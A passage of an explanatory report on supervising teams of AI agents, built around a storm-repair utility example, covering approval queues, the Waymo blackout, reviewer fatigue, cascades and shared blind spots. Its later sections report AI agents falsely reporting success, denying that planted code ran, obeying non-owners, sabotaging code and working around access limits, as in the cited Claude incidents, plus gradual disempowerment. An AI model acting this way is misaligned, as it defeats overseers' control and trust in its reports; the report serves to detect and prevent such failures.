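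Supervising agents may also be tiring. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, surveyed 1,488 US workers about mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the risk was highest among people who used several tools or oversaw several agents. A survey cannot show whether supervision caused the fatigue, because demanding jobs may both tire people and lead them to use more AI.

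### A queue of approvals

Suppose each of the twelve depots sends two approval requests an hour to one reviewer in the control room, who can handle 30 an hour. The reviewer is busy 80% of the time, which seems to leave plenty of room. But requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, so a queue forms. In the standard model of such a queue, the mean time to an answer, including the two minutes of handling, is:

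60 ÷ (requests handled per hour − requests arriving per hour) minutes

| Requests an hour | Reviewer busy | Mean time to an answer | Answers that take over 28 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 6% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 25% |
| 28.5 | 95% | 40 minutes | 50% |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | – |

A well-informed centre lost its advantage over two moderately coupled depots when its answers were delayed by 28 minutes. At 24 requests an hour across the whole network, the average answer arrives well within that limit. An increase of only 4.5 requests an hour, to 28.5, pushes the average delay past the limit, and the depots would then do better to decide alone. For choosing the next fault, the limit was little more than a minute, so the reviewer is too slow even with an empty queue.

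The figures are long-run averages, and at 28.5 requests an hour a queue that starts empty could take days to reach a mean time of 40 minutes. Queues also recover slowly. A reviewer who is 18 requests behind and then receives 24 an hour catches up by only six an hour, so clearing the backlog takes three hours. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue reduces the mean time at 28.5 requests an hour from 40 minutes to less than three.

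The model assumes that requests arrive independently, which is often untrue in an emergency. If all twelve agents meet the same unfamiliar road-closure code and ask about it at the same time, the last one waits 24 minutes, even if the reviewer was free beforehand.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

A surge of this kind happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets, some in the middle of intersections.

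Waymo explained the problem three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Many cars sent requests at about the same time, creating a backlog that left some waiting for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

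According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain later told city supervisors that the cars had few problems early in the blackout. He said that as they met more dark traffic signals towards evening, their requests increasingly overloaded the remote workers.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) quotes Waymo's figures that 829 cars operated in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently counting each stoppage as a separate car. In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it.

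The rest of the filing shows how the delays spread to other services:

- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.
- A stalled car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Ending new rides did not immediately clear the cars already on the streets.

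Waymo and the city give different accounts of how often emergency crews had to deal with the cars. Waymo told California's regulator that its cars had obstructed crews in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo told KQED that crews had moved a car by hand twice, but the city counts at least four incidents in which crews moved cars. The city also says its staff recorded only some of the problems because they were busy with the emergency.

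These sources support Waymo's explanation of a backlog, but they do not show how many requests the cars sent or how many remote workers were on duty. Waymo (2026) later said it usually had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That ratio can work if cars rarely ask for help and ask at different times. The hotline had also shown problems earlier, in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

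Answering the queue faster might not have freed every car. Stanford CIS points out that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so someone would have had to move certain cars first. Remote workers who treat each car as a separate case may not see this.

Waymo's main remedy was to remove the need for cars to ask about each dark signal. Jain said the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, as ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports. The storm network's control room could similarly group identical requests and answer them once. That answer would need more care than usual, because a mistake would reach all twelve depots.

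### When reviewers keep up by checking less

The taxis waited for an answer, but a person with too much to review may approve things faster instead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling completed pull requests (proposed changes to its software) per engineer within a year, and it reached that goal in the tenth month.

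| Code review at the company | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | About twice as many |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

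The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra work was therefore approved without comment or reviewed automatically.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. These rough measures would miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the software is to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools.

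A reviewer in the control room could hide an overload in the same way. If they spent one minute on each request instead of two, they could handle 60 an hour. At 28.5 requests an hour, the mean time to an answer would fall from 40 minutes to two. A manager who tracked only the waiting time would see a large improvement and would not know that the reviewer was spending half as long on each request.

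### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias and approval fatigue make such quick approvals more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that builds up over a shift when a reviewer handles too many requests. Sending reviewers fewer requests reduces fatigue but does not cure automation bias, which can affect even the first request of the day.

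*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, and that they do not easily switch to careful analysis mid-task. Warnings may not be enough to make them switch. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, of whom 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

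IMDA suggests two measures for auditing reviewers. The override rate is how often they reject or change what an agent proposes, and the response time is how long they take. IMDA says that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and that a short response time may indicate automation bias or fatigue. A low override rate can also mean that the agent is good, as this example of 1,000 decisions shows:

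| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 10 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 9 | 9 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer overrides | 3 | 3 |
| Override rate | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Agent's errors that remain | 1 | 91 |

To tell the two apart, the organisation has to know how many errors there were to find. It can learn this by planting old cases with known answers in the queue, the same test that shows whether review is worth doing.

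Response time is also an unclear sign of how carefully someone reviewed a plan, since an expert may recognise a sound plan at once and a slow reviewer may have been distracted. It is most useful when compared with the minimum time needed to read the plan. At the average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute, a 500-word plan takes about two minutes to read, so someone who approves it after ten seconds has not read it all.

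Reviewers also need to see the right level of detail. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in one of its steps, while a person who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The paper recommends measuring what reviewers detect, how well they intervene, how long they take, how heavy their workload is and whether the system recovers.

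### When the reviewer is overloaded or out of reach

The simplest way to shorten the queue is to stop asking about actions that change nothing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that an agent may not need to interrupt anyone before a step that only reads information. If too many requests remain, or if the storm cuts the link to the reviewer, the organisation has four choices.

| Response | What happens | Main drawback |
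|---|---|---|
| Deny by default | The agent waits for an answer | Work stops, and stopping may be dangerous |
| Narrow the mandate | The agent continues with routine actions only | The storm may make routine actions risky |
| Hand authority to a neighbour | Another depot's manager or chief decides | They know less about the case and have their own work |
| Review a sample | The agent acts, and a person checks some decisions later | Nobody corrects the errors outside the sample |

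The last choice works when reviewers are overloaded but not when contact is lost, because it still needs a reviewer. The stopped taxis show the weakness of denying by default, since a taxi can safely wait for confirmation at the side of a road but not in an ambulance's path.

The three repair decisions need different responses, and switching a line off needs its own.

| Decision | If the reviewer is overloaded | If contact is lost |
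|---|---|---|
| Which fault next? | The agent acts, except in hospital cases, and a person checks a random fifth of the rest | The agent keeps to routine faults on roads that crews have already used |
| Lend a crew, where a person must approve? | The manager of a third depot decides | The same manager decides, if the depots can still reach each other; otherwise no new loans |
| Switch a line on? | The line stays off | The line stays off |
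| Switch a line off when someone is in danger? | Anyone able to do it safely acts at once | The same |

If all 28.5 hourly requests were about the next fault and a tenth involved hospitals, checking every hospital request and a fifth of the rest would leave the reviewer about eight cases an hour. Sampling would catch at most a fifth of the errors in the non-hospital requests, but it would show whether errors were becoming more common.

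The third depot's manager should have no stake in the crew being lent. The handover also needs fixed times, or the manager and the control room might both lend the same crew. For instance, the control room's authority over loans could lapse after 15 minutes without contact, and the manager could take over five minutes later. The right to switch a circuit on should never pass to anyone this way.

### Adjusting autonomy during the work

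In robotics, adjustable autonomy means changing, during a task, how much a machine may do alone. A person can make the change, a fixed rule can trigger it, or the agent can decide when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) tested the third approach by training an AI agent together with a simulated overseer. In the successful runs, the agent at first asked in about 85% of risky situations and soon asked in nearly all of them. In safe situations, it went from asking 40–50% of the time to less than 10%.

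A busy reviewer needs this pattern, but the simulation did not include overseer fatigue, and the training depended on knowing which situations were risky.

Letting agents ask less just because the queue is long would be dangerous. Requests pile up when conditions are unusual, which is also when an agent's judgement is least reliable. It is safer to reduce what the agents may do. The control room could narrow every agent's mandate when requests reach 26 an hour, at which point the mean time to an answer is 15 minutes, and restore it once requests have stayed below 22 an hour for an hour. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the mandates from changing back and forth every few minutes.

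### The time a person needs to take over

If an agent fails, a person has to understand the situation before acting. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people perform badly because they are not engaged in the task or aware of its state. Earlier work by the same researchers found that operators did better when they could control both the overall goal and individual robots. Crew chiefs might likewise stay more aware if they sometimes directed a crew themselves as well as setting priorities.

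Taking over a single machine with an obvious fault can be quick. In pilot tests for *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone fleets, manual control after a collision warning or a lost GPS signal took about 33 seconds, and the researchers allowed another five seconds to understand the situation. A chief who takes over forty open faults and four crews will need much longer.

Suppose the chief needs ten minutes to understand a depot's situation. Each depot has to choose a new fault to work on about every 45 minutes, so the chief can usually manage. But if one operator supervises all twelve agents and a faulty update stops them together, the operator needs two hours to understand every depot's situation, and about 32 choices come up in that time. An operator who can easily supervise twelve working agents may therefore be unable to take over when they all fail.

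The control room should base its staffing on how many depots people can take over, not only on how many agents they can watch. It can measure this on a quiet day by stopping an agent without warning and timing how long the chief takes to give each crew a sound instruction. It should then repeat the test with several agents at once, since a shared fault would stop them together.

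## How these networks fail and how to recognise it

Many failures happen while every person and agent is still busy, which makes them harder to notice than an agent that stops working. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of AI agents, found that runs with wrong results often finished without any error signal. People who run such a network must therefore look for other signs of failure.

### A catalogue of failures in AI teams

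*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) contains the best-known catalogue of failures in systems of multiple large language model (LLM) agents. For an early version, experts examined five open-source systems working on 150 tasks and identified 14 types of failure (*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, 2025). To cover more material, the researchers had a language model apply the experts' categories (*Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, 2026). The collection now holds 1,642 records from seven systems (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026).

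The 14 types fall into three groups:

- Faults in the design, such as an agent that ignores its role or keeps repeating a step.
- Misalignment between agents, such as poor communication or conflicting objectives.
- Weak checking, where agents accept a bad result or stop at the wrong time.

Cemri and colleagues gave agents clearer roles and organised them differently, but these changes were not enough on their own. They also expected some types of failure to persist with better models. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their argument that even sophisticated people can fail badly in a flawed organisation.

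The catalogue is a useful checklist, but it can't be used to predict how often a storm network would fail. It covers teams of software agents without human members, and it counts failures without measuring the harm they do. Many of its labels also come from a language model. MAESTRO used three more models to explain failed runs, and they sometimes gave different causes for the same failure.

Some failures do not fit well under any single type in the catalogue. For example, in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of agents estimated probabilities, and one team settled on a midpoint between its members' views.

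### Cascades

In a cascade, one member's wrong output becomes another's input, and later members treat it as fact. Suppose a fault report lists the wrong circuit. The dispatch agent sends a crew there, a neighbouring depot lends another crew to cover the gap, and a notice on the website gives six o'clock as the time power will return. Correcting the report isn't enough, because someone also has to recall both crews and update the notice.

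In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, one forecasting team worked in sequence, with each agent building on the work of the one before. The later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance, but the team still gave a confident probability. This is one case study, so it shows how a cascade can happen but not how common cascades are.

An early sign of failure is confidence that grows from step to step although nobody has added evidence. The control room can look for this by tracing a few randomly chosen decisions back to the original observations. If ten decisions depend on one unconfirmed report, someone should check that report before the network bases another decision on it.

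Wang and Liu list agents that act on outdated facts among the typical failures of AI-run software projects. Every important fact should therefore carry its source, its time and the name of anyone who has confirmed it. The network also needs a record of who used each fact, so that corrections can reach all of them.

### Decisions that conflict

Two members can each make a sensible decision and still cause harm together. IMDA gives an illustrative example in which one agent grants refunds that another blocks. In 2002, a conflict between human and automated instructions led two aircraft to collide over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. A controller told one crew to descend, while their aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system told them to climb. The system on the other aircraft told its crew to descend. The first crew followed the controller and the second followed the system,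 so both aircraft descended.

The controller had been slow to notice the danger, but his instruction to one aircraft would have separated the two if the other had stayed level. The collision-avoidance system's instructions would also have worked if both crews had followed them. German investigators found that the rules on combining the two sources of instruction were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system when it conflicts with a controller.

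Interactions between AI agents can make existing failures more common and create new ones, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Many of these failures come from unreliable agents, but some occur when each agent competently pursues its own goal.

In the storm, one agent might try to restore customers quickly while another tries to limit overtime. The first calls out a tired crew and the second sends it home. The control room could detect this conflict early by counting how often one member cancels another's instruction within an hour. The remedy is to agree beforehand which goal takes priority. For example, a crew might be allowed to exceed the overtime limit for hospital faults but not for house faults, and never to exceed its legal limit on working hours.

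An interface that nobody owns, such as the rounding step in the AI teams' invoices, may produce no reversals. Finding that kind of conflict requires testing the combined result.

### Reactions too fast for people to follow

Automated decision-makers can also react to each other faster than anyone can step in. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards.

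A joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how this happened. The market was already nervous when an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The resales raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster.

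This was dangerous because the program's own sales could make it sell faster. If each contract it sells leads to *m* trades in the next minute, its sales alone create a volume of 0.09*m* times the previous minute's. If *m* exceeds about 11, the volume grows and the program sells faster every minute, even if nobody wants to buy more contracts.

An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, but many individual shares traded elsewhere kept falling, and a few sold for a penny. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares too. A trader in London later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day, so the programs were not the only cause.

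Dispatch agents that recalculate their plans every minute could cause a slower version of the same problem. If Depot 3 redirects a crew, Depot 4's best plan changes, which then changes Depot 3's again. The crew could receive six destinations in half an hour and reach none of them. The early sign is that plans change faster than crews can carry them out.

A circuit breaker for the storm network might let a crew's destination change twice in half an hour. After the second change, the crew would keep its current job until an operator had looked at the case. The breaker needs to work across all twelve depots, because stopping the changes at one depot might only move the problem to its neighbours.

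### Shared blind spots

Adding more checkers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three checkers each get 10% of cases wrong and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose that in half of all cases the checkers are always right or wrong together, perhaps because they rely on the same clue. Voting doesn't help in those cases, so the majority is wrong in 10% of them. Overall, the majority is wrong in 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4% of cases.

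| Checkers | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if half the cases are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% |

With half the cases shared, no number of extra checkers can bring the error rate below 5%.

AI models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had four options and each model picked a wrong one at random, they would agree a third of the time.

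The correlation was stronger between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It was also stronger between more accurate models, so better models may make fewer mistakes but be more likely to make the same ones. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, but it makes a vote between the models less reliable whatever the cause.

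Checkers that almost never disagree may be excellent or may share a blind spot. Planting known errors can show which. Suppose a control room hides 200 errors in the queue and each of two checkers misses 20. If their misses are independent, about two errors should get past both. If 11 do, the overlap is about what we would expect if the two acted as a single checker on half the cases and independently on the rest.

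The best remedy is to give one checker different evidence, not just a different model. For example, two copies of an agent might read the same fault report while a chief calls the crew. The voting rule also matters, because two copies that always agree will always outvote the chief. If each of the three is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. If any disagreement instead puts the decision on hold, a wrong decision gets through only when all three are wrong. When the chief's errors are independent of the copies' errors, that happens in 1% of cases, and 18% of decisions have to wait.

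### Expertise that the group averages away

A group can also go wrong even when one member knows the answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four language models that discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted.

In one exercise, the teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. One model on each team received NASA's expert reasoning. The teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert model's own ranking. Naming the expert did not help, as teams that were told which member it was had 82% more error. Earlier studies found that human teams could match an identified expert.

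The teams' discussions showed why they lost some of their expert's advantage. In one, the expert explained that a heating unit was unnecessary because the landing site was in sunlight and the spacesuits controlled their own temperature. A colleague acknowledged the expert's "valid points" but proposed a compromise that moved the heating unit up the list. In two of the three exercises, teams whose members compromised more did worse, and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better. The pattern in the third was similar but could have been due to chance. Larger teams lost more of the expert's advantage.

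These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small by current standards. Stronger models answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and got better results.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
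| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that, when teams did not know who the expert was, they fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal team that always picks the member who is right. Their shortfall against the best single model was small on every benchmark except mathematics. Teams that knew the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. But the researchers chose the expert separately for each question from how well the models had done on it, and an organisation would rarely have that information.

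One advantage of compromise is that it can protect a team from sabotage. When the researchers told one member to sabotage the team, its results hardly changed, because the others diluted the bad advice just as they did good advice.

In the storm, a chief who knows about the flooded bridge might say that a drive will take 50 minutes, while three agents each estimate 12. The average, about 21 minutes, would be too low by more than half. To detect this kind of failure, the depot can record everyone's estimate before the discussion and look for final answers that fall between those estimates. The remedy is to let the person with the relevant knowledge decide that point, and to reopen it only if someone brings a new fact.

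### Misread authority and false reports

An agent may follow instructions from someone with no right to give them, or report that it has finished a job when it has not. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems. In the study, six agents had their own email accounts and file storage, shared a chat service, and could run commands on a computer. Twenty researchers worked with the agents for two weeks and tried to make them fail.

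In the eleven main case studies, some agents obeyed people other than their owners, revealed sensitive information or passed unsafe practices to other agents. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported that it had succeeded when the state of the system showed that it had not.

The agents also resisted some attacks, such as a request to help forge an email. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so the study shows that these failures can happen in a realistic setting, but not how often they would happen in ordinary use.

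*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a planted file took the place of a software component that the agent meant to use. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents showed some awareness of the risk in 46 of these, but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports, so someone who read only those reports would have missed most of the incidents. In three of the 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

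A depot can catch false reports by checking them against meters and truck positions. It can detect a failure of authority by looking for actions that no authorised person requested. A chat message under Helen Marsh's name does not prove she sent it, so the dispatch agent should accept changes to its mandate only through her signed credential.

### Limits that agents work around

An agent that reaches a limit may look for another way to get the same result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by its model Claude during tests and everyday work at the company. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening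 services to get past limits in its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company said the cases it had found had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

After more serious incidents earlier in the year, Anthropic had already built software that detects when a model tries aggressively to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

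The Depot 7 agent could get around its spending limit without breaking into any system. It is allowed to spend up to £500 on each tree-cutting job, so it might split a £900 job into two. Software that checks each payment separately would allow both. A limit on total spending at each site would prevent this.

Auditors should look for agents that respond to a blocked action by trying another way to get the same result. Blocking only the first attempt leaves the agent free to try again, so a serious block should stop the task until a person has reviewed it. Auditors should also record every attempt, even harmless ones, because the next one might succeed.

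### Lost responsibility

After a failure, people may blame whoever was nearest to it, even if that person had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator of an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

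Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. An account that covers only their errors omits the decisions about automation and training that left them unprepared.

Responsibility can also move away from people before anything goes wrong. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom worked for organisations that listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. In the experiment that followed, managers had 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing errors. The researchers told some that an AI tool had produced the documents, some that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and others that a human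 employee called Alex had.

The label made no clear difference among all 813 managers in the analysis, but it did matter among those whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts.

| Managers with AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score for finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07, or 16% lower |
| Asked for another review | 50% | +22 percentage points |
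| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Share they gave the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

Managers in this test gained money by asking for an extra review if they had missed most of the errors, and lost money otherwise. Calling the author a human employee did not have the same effects, so delegation alone does not explain them.

This result is only suggestive. If 23% of the final sample had AI agents on their charts, that group contained about 190 managers, or roughly 60 per label. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version of the study, points out that this was not the main comparison the researchers had planned. The researchers also did not observe whether the extra reviews caught the errors that managers had missed.

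Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an organisation where people respond to an agent's errors by asking why "Kevin" made a mistake. That question draws attention away from whoever gave the agent the task.

A rise in requests for second opinions is an early sign of lost responsibility, especially if the cases have not become harder. These requests can also create a new approval backlog. Another early sign is a series of investigations that all end with "operator error". Wiles and colleagues recommend naming an accountable person for each agent and setting minimum standards for review. The named person also needs enough time, information and power to stop the agent, or they will just be blamed for failures they could not prevent.

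### Influence that nobody chose to give up

People's overall influence can shrink even when it is clear who is responsible for every decision. Suppose that every six months a utility hands its AI agents a tenth of the decisions that people still make. Each step saves time and causes no visible harm, and nobody ever proposes handing over most of the decisions. But after five years people make only 35% of the original decisions, and after ten years 12%.

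These steps may become hard to reverse. Crew chiefs have few decisions left to make, so the company does not replace those who retire. The remaining chiefs lose practice, and new software is designed for an agent to be in charge. If a manager then wants to take the work back from the agents, nobody is ready to do it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to whole societies. It argues that governments and companies respond to people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems supplied these instead, governments and companies would have less reason to respond to people, even if elections and laws stayed the same. Competition would encourage each organisation to keep replacing people, because one that kept them in slower roles would lose to its rivals.

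The reply is that the 12% could include everything that matters, because influence does not depend on how many decisions people make. A manager who sets the priorities for every repair may have more influence than a chief who chooses which faults to repair one at a time. Delegation can also give people time for the decisions they care about most, and they can withdraw an agent's authority if they dislike the results.

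The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will still be able to withdraw authority once they depend on AI systems. A utility can test this by running one district without agents for a day each year and recording how far repairs fall behind. If the delay grows every year, the utility is becoming less able to withdraw authority in practice. Someone also needs to review all the delegations together, because each manager sees only the small step they approved.

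### Signs, causes and remedies

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence grows without new evidence | Cascade | Record each fact's source and users, and send corrections to all of them |
| Members keep reversing each other's decisions | Conflicting goals | Agree in advance which goal takes priority |
| Plans change faster than crews can act | Automated deciders reacting to each other | A circuit breaker across the whole network |
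| Checkers miss the same planted errors | Shared blind spot | Give one checker different evidence, and hold decisions on which they disagree |
| The final answer lies between the expert's and everyone else's | Suppressed expertise | Let the person with the knowledge decide that point |
| An agent acts on a request from someone without authority | Misread authority | Accept changes only through signed credentials |
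| A report of success does not match meters or truck positions | False report of completion | Check the result independently |
| A new attempt follows a blocked action | An agent working around a limit | End the task, alert a person and limit the total result |
| Requests for second opinions rise, or every investigation blames the operator | Lost responsibility | Name an accountable person who has the time and power to act |
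| Working without agents gets harder each year | Many small delegations | Practise taking work back, and review all delegations together |
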